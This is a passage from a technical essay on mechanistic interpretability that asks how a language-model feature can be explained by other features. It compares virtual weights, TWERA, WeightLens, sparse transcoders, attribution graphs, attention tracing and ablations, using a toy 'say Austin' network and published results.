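Ameisen and colleagues mostly avoid these difficulties by fixing the attention shares and divisors at their values on a single prompt, which gives the attribution graphs discussed in the next section. One could instead calculate separate weights for each attention head, but they point out that this would help only if one also understood where each head attends, and that it would miss effects that pass through several heads in a row.

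They had more success with virtual weights on a narrow task. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only the features that were active on at least ten of them. Most of the remaining connections made sense. For example, features for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, or 7 to 8, feed into features for saying a number that ends in 5. Limiting the features to one task removes most interference because it excludes unrelated features, such as one for recipes. Outside such cases, they found the connections between features rather difficult to understand.

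### Weighting by co-activation

A more general remedy is to reduce the virtual weights of features that are rarely active together. Ameisen and colleagues do this with a measure called target-weighted expected residual attribution, or TWERA:

$$\text{TWERA}_{st} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_t\, a_s]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\; V_{st}.$$

The expectations are averages over a large body of text. The fraction is the source's average activation, with each token weighted by the target's activation there. A source that is never active on the same token as the target gets 0, however large its virtual weight.

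On the four inputs of the toy network, the target is active only on the first, so the fraction is each source's activation on that input. It is 0 for the recipe feature and 1 for the other four. Multiplying by the virtual weights gives 2 for "Texas", 2 for "capital" and 0 for the other three, which is the right answer. Both factors are needed, because co-activation alone would also include E and "Dallas", and the virtual weights alone would also include the recipe feature.

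TWERA also gave a much more interpretable list of connections for the feature that promotes names of games. It kept the most sensible of the original connections, such as one to a feature for ultimate frisbee, and removed many unrelated ones.

However, the explanation now depends on the data. Adding the recipe from the capital of France to the four inputs raises the recipe feature's score from 0 to 2 and lowers that of "Texas" from 2 to 0.67, although the network has not changed. The target's activation on the recipe is 2, so this text counts twice as much as the question about Texas.

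Co-activation can also dominate the result. Ameisen and colleagues found that many extremely small virtual weights had strong TWERA values. E drops out in the toy network because its virtual weight is exactly 0, but in a real dictionary that weight would almost always be slightly positive or negative. A correlated feature with a tiny weight can then have a larger TWERA value than a genuine source that is active less often. *Circuit Insights* raises the same concern, that TWERA weights often diverge from the original weights and are sensitive to the choice of dataset.

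TWERA also handles inhibition badly. Suppose the toy network had an "Ohio" feature with a virtual weight of −3. If someone in Texas asked for the capital of Ohio, the sum would be 2 + 2 − 3 − 3 = −2, and "Ohio" would rightly keep the network from outputting "Austin". But the target is never active when "Ohio" is, so "Ohio" gets a TWERA of 0. TWERA therefore can't distinguish a feature that suppresses the target from one that is unrelated to it.

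Turner and colleagues tried a more direct approach. They rewrote a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and no normalisation as about 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, transcoder features and outputs. They then scored weights on effectiveness and helpfulness. A weight's effectiveness is an estimate of how much the model's output probabilities would change without it. Its helpfulness is how much worse the model's predictions become without it, so a weight that makes predictions worse has negative helpfulness.

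One of their examples shows how much inhibition can matter. A feature is active on line breaks within repeated declarations in computer code. Its largest positive weights come from positions in the text, so a list of those weights would wrongly suggest that it tracks position. Position also reaches the feature through attention, and the two contributions almost cancel, leaving a roughly constant amount. The most effective weights are negative ones from whitespace tokens. Attention provides similar input at line breaks and at other whitespace, and the negative weights keep the feature from being strongly active on the other whitespace.

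Across the whole model, nearly all of the most effective weights were helpful, but the moderately effective ones were a mix of helpful and harmful. The prediction loss was about 3.33 nats at the end of training. Removing the least effective 70% of weights raised it by only about 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. Removing the same share of weights chosen by size raised the loss far more.

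That leaves about 50 million weights (15% of 331 million), 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. In a random sample, 47.6% of the weights were helpful on average, so better detection of interference probably wouldn't shorten the list much without discarding weights that help. Turner and colleagues conclude that the model is still dense in these units and that better units are more promising than better filters. I find this convincing for their model, although they used only one transcoder, and some of its features had several meanings.

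### WeightLens

*Circuit Insights* filters virtual weights without going back to a large dataset. Its method, WeightLens, assumes that a connection is meaningful only if it is far stronger than the others. It also assumes that if the weights strongly link a token to a feature, and the link reflects what the feature really does, then the token should activate the feature in any context or in none. The method works through the layers from first to last, in three steps:

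1. Compare the target's encoder vector with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary, and its decoder vector with every output token. Keep the outliers, meaning tokens whose score is more than 4 standard deviations above the mean in GPT-2 small, or 4.5 in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B.
2. Calculate the virtual weights from the features of each earlier layer. Keep the features that are more than 3 standard deviations above the mean, and add the tokens in their descriptions to the list of candidates.
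3. Run the model on the candidate input tokens and keep only those that activate the target. Then merge different forms of the same word. Output tokens are optional, since this test can't confirm them.

The third step is essential because about 22 features in a dictionary of 16,384 would pass the threshold of 3 even if the virtual weights were pure, normally distributed noise. The test removes wrong tokens inherited from earlier features, but it can't restore tokens that those features' descriptions missed.

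This works well for features that respond to particular words. A language model graded descriptions of about 250 features per layer, and rated the WeightLens descriptions about as good as, or better than, those based on activating examples. The WeightLens descriptions were generally better at specifying text that activates a feature. However, they missed more of the text that activates it, which suggests that many features also depend on context in ways that WeightLens doesn't detect.

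WeightLens produced validated descriptions for 58.8% of features in GPT-2 small, 32.7% in Gemma and 25.4% in Llama. In Gemma and Llama, the share was lowest in the middle layers. Layer 12 of Gemma had few validated features, even though only about six features are active there at a time, because most features in that layer respond to very specific patterns in context. Descriptions based on activating examples were also poor for the features on which WeightLens failed, so these features are probably hard for both methods.

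"Say Austin" would be one of the failures. The candidates would include words for Texas, capitals and recipes. Run separately, they bring the sum to −1, −1 and 0, so none of them activates the target. The test correctly rejects the recipe words, but it also rejects both real causes, because each needs the other. Any feature that requires a combination of sources has this problem, and an explanation in terms of other features would be most useful for such features.

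WeightLens also uses source features only to find tokens. Its final description is a label consisting of a list of words, without the features that supplied them. CircuitLens, its companion method, uses the contributions on particular inputs to handle context.

### Training for fewer connections

If ordinary training produces too many connections to read, one can train the dictionary or the model to have fewer. jacobcd52's *Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders* does this for a dictionary. Training switches each virtual weight on or off, with a penalty for each one left on. The remaining connections are the same for every input. Interference should disappear because it is penalized and contributes nothing to the reconstruction, while a useful negative weight can stay. In the toy network, this would ideally turn off the recipe feature and keep "Ohio".

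In Pythia-70m, a small six-layer language model, many of the features and connections made sense. For example, a feature for biographies, especially their sections on education, depended on features for words such as "university" and "faculty". But reconstruction error was high and increased as the number of connections fell. Part of the error remained even with every connection on, because each layer's errors feed into the next. Many features also stopped activating during training, though the same happened in ordinary dictionaries trained the same way.

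A feature for capitalised words after "of" still had 169 connections. Most of them came from features for "of" in slightly different contexts, where a single "of" feature would have been enough. So a target can have few real causes but a long list of sources if the dictionary divides each cause into many features. The method also takes its attention patterns from the original model and doesn't explain them. jacobcd52 doubted that the method gave much more insight than reading the largest virtual weights of a standard dictionary, but had not compared the two.

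Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, take a less strict approach. They train one sparse autoencoder on an MLP's input and another on its output, and penalise the dependence of the output features on the input features. They measure this dependence by the derivative $J_{ij}$, which shows how much output feature $i$ changes when input feature $j$ increases slightly. The penalty is

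$$\frac{\lambda}{k^2}\sum_{i,j} |J_{ij}|,$$

where $k$ is the number of features active at once in each dictionary and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $k = 32$, there are at most 1,024 non-zero derivatives per token, which makes the calculation feasible.

In Pythia-410m, a moderate penalty, with $\lambda$ about 0.5, made large derivatives much rarer. Prediction loss was only slightly worse than with ordinary autoencoders, and interpretability scores were similar. In the smaller Pythia-160m, the quality measures worsened once $\lambda$ exceeded 1. Farnik and colleagues repeated the experiment on models with random weights and found far less sparsity, so the method seems to pick up something that the models learned.

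A derivative describes only a small change, and a larger one might have a different effect. To check this, Farnik and colleagues lowered input activations, which are typically about 2.5, by 1. In 97.7% of pairs, the derivative predicted the size of the resulting change almost exactly. This strongly supports using derivatives here, but the method covers only one MLP at a time. The important sources can also differ from token to token, so the method doesn't provide one explanation for all inputs, which was part of the appeal of virtual weights.

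The most radical option is to change the language model itself. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. The units are the model's own neurons and channels, so there is no dictionary to introduce reconstruction errors.

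One model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. An early MLP layer contains a neuron that is positive for both kinds of mark and another that is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type. The full circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Its four main components have 41 connections to the whole network, so someone could plausibly find those 9 without knowing the task. In a circuit that counts nested brackets, 6 channels had 283 connections, and Gao and colleagues thought that circuit would be hard to trace without examples of the task.

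The bracket circuit passed a demanding test, though. It averages a signal for open brackets over the preceding text, so the signal should become too weak in a long list. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the complete model would close long nested lists wrongly, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

Across 20 such tasks, the sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same prediction loss. But sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary ones to reach the same level of ability, and Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. The researchers also trained sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with learned translations between the two sets of activations. Changing the quotation-mark channel in a sparse model then changed the ordinary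 model's choice of mark as expected. This might make the method useful for existing models, but the researchers call the results preliminary.

Later evidence is mixed on whether sparse weights are easier to explain. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights can be interpreted one at a time in weight-sparse models, but not in Pythia-70m. However, Turner and colleagues cite a replication by Drori, who found that the small circuits extracted from weight-sparse models can be unfaithful to what the models compute.

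## Can a feature be explained by what contributed to it on one input?

Virtual weights are hard to read largely because they have to cover every input at once. Explaining why "say Austin" was active on one question is easier. On a single input, most features are inactive and the attention shares have definite values, so we can calculate how much each source added to the target. These amounts are called attributions, and under this definition, the list of them is the explanation of the feature on that input.

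### From a model to a graph

The basic formula comes from *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), which multiplies the source's activation on the input by the virtual weight between the two features. Ameisen and colleagues built this into a larger procedure that produces an attribution graph, a diagram of how the features active on one prompt contributed to one another and to the output. For a given prompt, it has four steps:

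1. Replace each MLP layer with transcoder features.
2. At each layer and token, add an error term equal to the difference between the MLP's real output and the transcoder's reconstruction. The activations now match the original model's exactly.
3. Freeze the attention shares and the divisors used in normalisation at their values on this prompt.
4. For each source and target, multiply the source's activation by the strength of its connection to the target. This strength is the virtual weight plus the effect of every path through attention heads, each scaled by the frozen attention shares.

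The first three steps produce what Ameisen and colleagues call the local replacement model. The fourth step produces the edges of the graph. The graph's nodes are the active features, the prompt's token embeddings, the error terms and the candidate output tokens.

A target's input before its threshold is then exactly the sum of its incoming edges, plus a constant. As with virtual weights, the target's dot product with the residual stream splits into one term per source. Because of the error terms, nothing is missing from the sum, and because of the freezing, attention and normalisation only multiply each term by a fixed number:

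$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\, w_{st} + \sum_k u_{kt} + c_t.$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of source feature $s$, $w_{st}$ is its connection to the target, $u_{kt}$ is the contribution of an embedding or error term, and $c_t$ is the constant.

On the toy network's question about the capital of the state that Dallas is in, "Texas" contributes 2, "capital" contributes 2 and the constant is −3, so the sum is 1. The recipe feature contributes nothing because its activation is 0, although its connection is 3. E, "question about a US state's capital", is active but also contributes nothing because its connection is 0. The definition therefore excludes both the interference and the common cause. "Dallas" has no edge to the target but does have one to "Texas", so it correctly appears one step further back in the graph.

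The constant is easy to overlook. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies circuit tracing to a diffusion model, collects biases and other constant terms into one number for each target and leaves that number out of the decomposition. In the toy network, this would leave only "Texas 2, capital 2". Without the −3, a reader couldn't tell that each source is too weak to activate the target alone.

### The acronym example

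Ameisen and colleagues gave their 18-layer model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and the model completed it with "DAG". In the graph, features active on the word "Digital" contribute to features that promote a D in the right position, and features active on "Analytics" and "Group" do the same for A and G. These letter features explain the "say DAG" feature on this prompt, because they activated it. The "say DAG" feature then raises the score of the output token, and features that detect an acronym also contribute to the output directly.

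Even this account is a simplification. Three features are active on "Digital", each for different spellings or contexts of the word. Only the word's first letter matters here, so the researchers combined the three into a supernode, a group of features they treat as one because its members seem to play the same role.

The full graph is too large to read because each token has around a hundred active features, and even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph by estimating each node's influence on the output. They take the absolute values of the edges into each node and scale them to add up to 1. A path's influence is the product of its scaled edges, and a node's influence is the sum over all its paths to the output. In the toy network, "Texas" and "capital" would each have an influence of 0.5 on the target. "Dallas" would also have 0.5 if it were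 the only source of "Texas".

By default, pruning the graph keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500, while the share of the behaviour that the graph explains falls by only 20%. A graph's completeness score measures how much of the input to its important nodes comes from sources other than error terms and pruned nodes. For a similar acronym prompt, the default graph, with 55 nodes, scored 0.70, and a graph with 236 nodes scored 0.87.

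### What the error terms hide

The local replacement model reproduces the original's activations exactly, but this is not evidence that the transcoder has learned the right features. Even with a randomly weighted transcoder, the activations would match, because the error terms would make up for its errors. If a transcoder gives the "Texas" feature an activation of 0.8 instead of 1, the feature contributes 1.6, the error term supplies the missing 0.4, and the sum is unchanged.

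A fairer test removes the error terms and runs the model on the transcoder features alone. With 10 million features, this replacement for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts. The figure might be higher on ordinary text, because Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts on which the original was right but less than 80% confident. Still, small errors compound from layer to layer. The transcoder's average reconstruction error was about 11.5% in this model, and 21.7% for the largest transcoder trained on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

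*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) makes this test central. It distinguishes how well a transcoder reconstructs MLP outputs from how well the whole replacement model predicts the original model's behaviour. It argues that predicting behaviour matters for explanation because the replacement should be able to account for that behaviour on its own.

Ameisen and colleagues also use a stricter measure than completeness, the replacement score, which is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt rather than to an error term. For a sentence from a patent document that ends in "telephone", the graph from their cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 on completeness and 0.61 on replacement. With a separate transcoder for each layer, completeness was almost the same, at 0.78, but replacement fell to 0.37. An explanation can thus account for most of a target's immediate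 inputs even when much of the influence on it traces back to error terms in earlier steps.

A higher replacement score doesn't always mean better features. When *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) compared four transcoder designs on 100 prompts, the design with the worst reconstruction had the second-best replacement score. That design allowed 452 active features per token, while two of the others were limited to 360, and the additional features created more paths for influence to bypass the error terms.

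Nothing in the graph feeds into an error term, so an explanation that reaches one has to stop there. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, a user asks Haiku for a malicious office macro in scrambled spelling and the model refuses. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words are error terms, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal features came from.

Friedman and Song (2026), in *Circuit-Diff*, found the same problem when they edited single facts in Gemma 2 2B, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands, but kept the transcoder that other researchers had trained on the unedited model. On prompts about the changed fact, the replacement score fell by a median of about 0.3 and completeness by about 0.06. On prompts about other facts, neither changed much. The error terms had absorbed part of the change that the graphs were supposed to explain.

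Leaving the error terms out of the graph doesn't solve the problem. Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) left them out in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* because they couldn't interpret them, though they acknowledged that the terms seem to help the model perform. Suppose the toy network's transcoder puts "Texas" at 0.8 and "capital" at 0.7. Without error terms, the sum is 1.6 + 1.4 − 3 = 0, so the target is inactive in the graph even though it is active in the real network.

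### Pruning for the output or for the target

Most attribution graphs start from an output token, and pruning keeps what influences that token. This suits Sharkey's instruction poorly, because the instruction is to explain a feature. If "say Austin" is active but the model outputs another word, whatever contributed to that feature may have little influence on the output, and pruning could remove it.

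Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, show how different the two kinds of graph can be. They studied a probe, a simple classifier that detects a concept such as toxicity from the residual stream. The probe's score, like the input to a feature, is a dot product between the residual stream and a fixed direction, so the same procedure works for both. They built one graph for the probe and one for the next token on the same prompts, then ablated the features that appeared in only one graph.

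In Gemma 2 2B, ablating the features found only in the toxicity graph lowered the average toxicity score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next token. Ablating those found only in the token graph changed the next token every time but left the toxicity score at 101.8. The token graph therefore left out features that accounted for more than half of the toxicity score. The separation was less clear for truthfulness. In Gemma, ablating the features found only in the probe graph lowered the truthfulness score by less than a third and changed the next token in 25% of cases. In Llama 3.2 1B, it had almost no effect on the score.

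Ge and colleagues had already traced hidden features directly. One of their target features in GPT-2 small is active inside square brackets. In the text "[1 1 1 [2] 3]", a feature for the opening bracket contributed 104.1% of the target's activation at "1", 102.6% at "2" and 314.2% at "3". These percentages can exceed 100 because other contributions are negative. The figure is much higher at "3" because the inner bracket has closed by then, and a feature for closing brackets suppresses the target, cancelling most of what the opening brackets add.

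A percentage of the activation is therefore a bad measure of importance. As the total approaches zero, every source's percentage grows without limit.

Contributions to a second target feature were more spread out. This feature is active on the second "Web" in a text about the WebM video format, and it promotes "M" as the next token. One feature for the earlier "M" supplied 35.0% of the target's activation, and seven others supplied another 33.0%. Attention heads carried most of this contribution from the first "M" to the second "Web". But these figures don't show why the heads attended to that "M" rather than another word.

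### Why the information moved

Freezing attention leaves this question open in every attribution graph. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that the direct effects in such a graph are exact but exclude a feature's effect on the attention patterns. In the acronym example, the word "National" has almost no influence in the graph, but Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the model attends, which their graph can't show.

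An attribution graph can leave out the main part of the explanation. Given the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". Its attribution graph shows that features on the earlier "Sally" contributed to the "say Sally" feature, which is unsurprising. The graph doesn't show that the model picked out the earlier "Sally" because "Aunt" came before it.

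Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fill in much of this gap. Before a head's attention shares are calculated, each pair of tokens gets a score, which depends on the residual stream at both tokens. If one writes each residual stream as a sum of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i,j} f_i\, g_j\, \big(d_i^\top W d_j\big) + \text{terms with biases and errors}.$$

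Here $f_i$ is the activation of feature $i$ at the token that attends, $g_j$ is the activation of feature $j$ at the token it attends to, $d_i$ and $d_j$ are their decoder vectors, and $W$ is the head's fixed matrix. Ge and colleagues had used the same decomposition on the WebM text. They found that a "Web" feature at the second "Web" interacts with a feature that, at the first "M", indicates that the previous token is "Web".

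Kamath and colleagues added a way to find which attention heads matter for a given edge. The number of possible routes through attention heads between two features grows exponentially with the number of layers separating them. They avoid this by training a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between neighbouring layers. Each route within an edge then passes through at most one head, so they can calculate each head's share of the edge.

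In the "Sally" example, the heads that carry the name to the end of the text combine two searches, one for any name and one for the names of aunts and uncles. The second search uses information from heads in earlier layers, where "first name" features on "Sally" interact with features on "Aunt" that mark a title before a name.

They also asked Haiku whether a banana is yellow, and whether it is red. A "plausible properties of things" feature is active in the first case and a "discordant statements" feature in the second. The researchers traced both features back and found that each got strong input from the word "banana". Differences between the features' sources did not explain why one feature was active and not the other. The attention heads that carried the input did explain it. "Yellow" and "banana" together increase the attention of one group of heads and decrease that of another, while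 "red" and "banana" do the reverse.

However, a token's share of attention also depends on the other tokens' scores, because the softmax function turns all the scores into shares that add up to 1. Suppose that in the toy network a head has to bring "Texas" from an earlier word, and only one other word competes for its attention. If the score of "Texas" is higher by 2, its share is 0.88, and the target's activation is 2 × 0.88 + 2 − 3 = 0.76. If the other word's score rises by 2, the share falls to 0.5 and the target's activation falls to 0, although every feature pair behind the score of "Texas" is unchanged. Kamath and colleagues can decompose the competing scores too, but they have no automatic way to find the ones that matter.

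Other gaps remain. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the model attended to the right option because of "correct answer" features there, but error terms hid much of how those features arose. Kamath and colleagues also left the role of word order for later work, although word order would presumably be needed for a text with several aunts. And because they use autoencoders instead of transcoders, edges that pass through an MLP are not linear and may hold only for very similar inputs.

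The number of heads and feature pairs is also a practical problem. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reduces it by training a model further so that its heads attend to fewer tokens. To account for 90% of an edge in the attribution graph, the sparse model needed on average 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer token pairs than ordinary GPT-2. This leaves less to explain, but it doesn't explain why each remaining head attends where it does.

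### The largest contributor and the difference

The banana example shows that two inputs can have similar sources and different results. The largest source on an input also may not account for the difference between that input and another. Suppose the toy network has another feature, for English text, that contributes 4 on every input, and the constant is −7 instead of −3, so the target behaves exactly as before. Suppose the network also has the "Ohio" feature from the previous section, with a weight of −3. The table compares the question about Texas with three other inputs.

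| Source | Contribution on the Texas question | Difference from "the capital of France" | Difference from a remark on Dallas | Difference from a Texan's question about Ohio's capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| "capital" | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| English text | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Ohio" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Constant | −7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

English text is the largest contributor, but it never affects whether the target is active. "Ohio" contributes nothing to the target on the Texas question, yet its absence is the only reason the target is active there and not on the Ohio question. Which source matters depends on which inputs are compared, and a list of contributions on one input doesn't include a comparison.

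Real graphs have features like the one for English text. Ameisen and colleagues simplify their diagrams by leaving out what they call boring but necessary features, such as one for "this is a math problem" in a sum. They suggest that comparing families of prompts might be a more principled way to exclude such features. They also recommend comparing pairs of prompts to find features that matter because they are inactive, since the graphs omit inactive features by default. For example, the researchers found Haiku's "can't answer" features, which known names suppress, by comparing questions about Michael Jordan with questions about an invented Michael Batkin.

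Some methods now compare contributions across inputs. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) measures how much each paragraph of a model's instructions contributes to an answer, then subtracts that paragraph's contribution when the user makes a neutral request. After the subtraction, the relevant paragraph's share rose in every case.

Friedman and Song tested comparing attribution graphs against ranking features by size. They compared the graphs of the original and edited models on the same prompt and ranked features by how much their role had changed. At first this ruled out few features, since 94% of those in a graph counted as newly active after the edit. They reduced this to 14% by keeping only changes larger than those on prompts about unedited facts.

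They then changed the activations of the top 5% of features in the unedited model. Without that filter, the features selected by comparison raised the new answer's score by 9.98, while the same number of features selected by influence raised it by 5.90. The two methods lowered the old answer's score about equally without the filter, and influence lowered it more with the filter. These results, from 24 edits, are moderate evidence that comparison helps find what produces a new result, but they don't show that it is better at finding what supported the old one.

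### From one input to many

An attribution graph holds for one prompt, but a feature is active on many, and Sharkey's procedure needs an explanation that covers them all. Ge and colleagues largely expect a target to be active again whenever its main contributor is, unless something new suppresses it, because the connections are fixed for a given attention pattern. The toy network is a counterexample. A remark on Dallas activates "Texas" and nothing that suppresses the target, but the target stays off. Ge and colleagues also warn that their findings might not hold in other settings.

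One could instead average the contributions over many inputs, as TWERA does for direct connections, but the average would hide which sources have to occur together. One could also look for what the graphs of different inputs share. *Query Circuits* (2025) does this for sentences that a model must complete with the correct one of two names. It compares circuits of 500 edges, some from different phrasings of one query and one from an average over 1,000 queries. Only 66 edges appear in all of them, and 23 are missing only from the circuit for the original wording. There seems to be a common mechanism, but the circuit for a single phrasing shows only part of it.

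Looking for shared features may fail if the dictionary is too fine-grained. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them.

*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* gives a convincing example of generalizing from one input to many. The researchers chose a random feature in GPT-2 small and tried to work out what activates it without reading any text that does. On one input, they calculated which earlier features contributed and at which tokens. They then used the fixed weights between the vocabulary and those features to find out what each one detects. From this they inferred that the current token was a semicolon and that earlier tokens included an opening bracket, a surname and a year. They guessed that the feature is active on semicolons in academic citations, and they found a similar pattern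 on a second input. When they finally read the texts, they found that the guess was right.

In this example, the candidate features came from contributions on single inputs, and fixed weights gave them a meaning that holds across inputs. The researchers were still guessing at the general rule. An input with a semicolon between two bracketed years but no surnames would change many features at once, and neither graph could show whether the target feature would still be active.

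## Can intervening on other features settle the matter?

A researcher can change two possible sources directly and observe the target, rather than wait for a text that happens to separate them. On the causal definition, an explanation is valid if it correctly predicts how changing the sources changes the target's activation. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, take the similar view that explaining anything means finding what makes a difference to it and being able to answer "what if things had been different?"

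Let $T(x;\, S \leftarrow v)$ be the target's activation on input $x$ after a researcher sets the sources $S$ to the values $v$, and let $g$ be the prediction that follows from the explanation. The explanation is valid if

$$\big|\,g(x;\, S \leftarrow v) - T(x;\, S \leftarrow v)\,\big| \le \varepsilon$$

for every input and every intervention in a chosen set, where $\varepsilon$ is the tolerated error.

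This excludes feature E, "question about a US state's capital", because switching it off has no effect on "say Austin". But the definition doesn't specify which values to give the sources, or whether the network's other features may respond to the change. Both choices affect which sources count.

### Switching a source off

The simplest intervention is ablation. The researcher runs the network on an input, sets one source to zero, lets the later layers recompute, and compares the target's activation before and after. The table shows the results for the toy network's first input, on which the target's activation is 1.

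| Source set to 0 | Fall in the target | Fall in the target if the other sources stay fixed | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A "Texas" | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| B "capital" | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| C "Dallas" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| D recipe | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E question about a US state's capital | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing "Texas" or "capital" lowers the sum from 1 to −1, which ReLU turns into 0. Removing "Dallas" switches off "Texas", with the same result. If the researcher holds "Texas" at 1, removing "Dallas" has no effect. "Dallas" therefore has a total effect of 1 and a direct effect of 0. A researcher needs the total effect to learn which facts in the question mattered, and the direct effect to learn which features the target takes as input.

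Ablating either "Texas" or "capital" removes the target's whole activation of 1. Their separate effects therefore sum to 2, but ablating both removes only 1, so these effects are not shares of the activation. The attributions do add up to the activation, since 2 + 2 − 3 = 1, but the attribution of 2 for "Texas" overstates the effect of ablating it, because the target can't fall below zero.

In larger models, researchers often use attribution to estimate the results of ablation because it takes less compute. Ablation needs a separate run of the model for every active feature at every token, whereas attribution uses the gradient (the rate at which the output changes with small changes in a feature's activity). *Scaling Monosemanticity* uses both to measure a feature's effect on the difference between the scores of two possible next words. The researchers ablated every active feature in their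 case studies and found a correlation of 0.8 between the two measures.

In one case, Claude 3 Sonnet had to name the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The researchers compared the right answer, "Sacramento", with "Albany". The five features with the largest ablation effects were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. The same five had the highest attribution, in a different order. Eight of the ten features with the highest attribution were also in the top ten by ablation, compared with only three of the ten most active features. When the question was about the biggest rival of Bryant's team, the California and Los Angeles features had little effect, as one would hope.

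The researchers call the example somewhat cherry-picked. It also concerns how features from one middle layer affect output words, so it doesn't show how well attribution predicts the effect of one hidden feature on another.

### When either source is enough

Ablation can miss every real source if the network has a backup. Suppose the target needs only one of two features, F and G, and has the formula

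$$T = 1 - \max(0,\; 1 - F - G).$$

When F and G are both on, the target is 1. Switching off either one alone leaves it at 1, so a researcher who ablated one feature at a time would conclude that neither matters. The gradient doesn't help, because a small decrease in F doesn't change the target.

| Change | Target that needs both sources | Target that needs either source |
|---|---|---|
| Both on, switch off one | −1 | 0 |
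| Both on, switch off both | −1 | −1 |
| Both off, switch on one | 0 | +1 |
| Both off, switch on both | +1 | +1 |

Switching off one feature at a time finds the necessary sources, and switching on one feature at a time finds the sufficient ones. Neither test alone can distinguish a target with two sources from every alternative. One could switch off features in pairs, but a token with 100 active features has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three.

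Backup mechanisms are a practical problem for ablations. Ameisen and colleagues often observed several mechanisms contributing to the same result in parallel, so they consider it too restrictive to count only necessary mechanisms. They also point out that features that were inactive at first may become active after an ablation and dampen its effect. The ablation would then measure how well the network performs without a source rather than what the source did when it was present.

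### Do perturbations spread as the graphs predict?

Attribution graphs need to be tested with interventions because they describe a replacement model. This model has the same activations as the original but could still respond differently when a feature is changed. Ameisen and colleagues therefore changed features in the original models and compared the results with the graphs.

Features in a cross-layer transcoder write to several layers, so subtracting a feature's output from each layer as the model runs can count its effect twice. The change in an early layer may already alter a later one before the feature's output is subtracted there too. To avoid this, the researchers calculated the changed MLP outputs once, imposed them on a chosen range of layers, and let the model run normally after that range. They call this constrained patching. They also kept the attention shares fixed.

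On 20 prompts, the researchers ablated every feature in the graph over a range of three layers and recorded the effect on later features. The rank correlation between influence in the graph and the size of the effect was 0.72, where 1 would mean that both ranked the pairs of features identically. Influence also predicted the effect on the model's output better than direct edges or activations did. This is good evidence that the graphs identify important sources. The test doesn't show the direction of the effects, because influence has no sign and the researchers used absolute values for the ablations too.

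Part of the agreement is also guaranteed. With attention fixed, a direct connection just multiplies the source's activation by a constant, so changing the source must change the target's input by the predicted amount. As Ameisen and colleagues put it, the direct effect comes "for free", and they are testing whether the change spreads correctly to further features. In the toy network, this kind of ablation could reveal a mistake about "Dallas", which acts through "Texas", but could hardly reveal one about "Texas" itself.

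A second experiment made the same changes in the replacement model and the original. One layer later, the resulting changes in activity had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. The changes differed more in size than in direction, perhaps because the replacement model doesn't recalculate normalisation. The graphs are therefore a reasonable guide to a source's effect on a target a few layers later, but a poor guide over many layers. This is a problem for Sharkey's procedure because it explains each feature by the features of every earlier layer.

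The case studies gave mostly supportive but coarser results. In the acronym example, suppressing the features for either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the features for "say DA", as the graph predicted. For the sum 36 + 59, Haiku's graph has separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the answer. When the researchers suppressed the feature for the final 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit matched that of 9 + 9. However, suppressing the feature for the final 9 gave 91, whereas 6 + 6 would suggest 92, so the match with 9 + 9 may be a coincidence. In most of these studies, the researchers changed whole groups of features, chose the layers that gave the largest effect, and checked only whether the effects went in the right direction.

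### Compared with what?

A researcher can also replace the source's activation on one input with its activation on a second input, rather than with zero. Geiger and colleagues call this an interchange intervention; it is also called activation patching or resampling ablation. It shows whether the difference in the source's activation between the two inputs affects the target.

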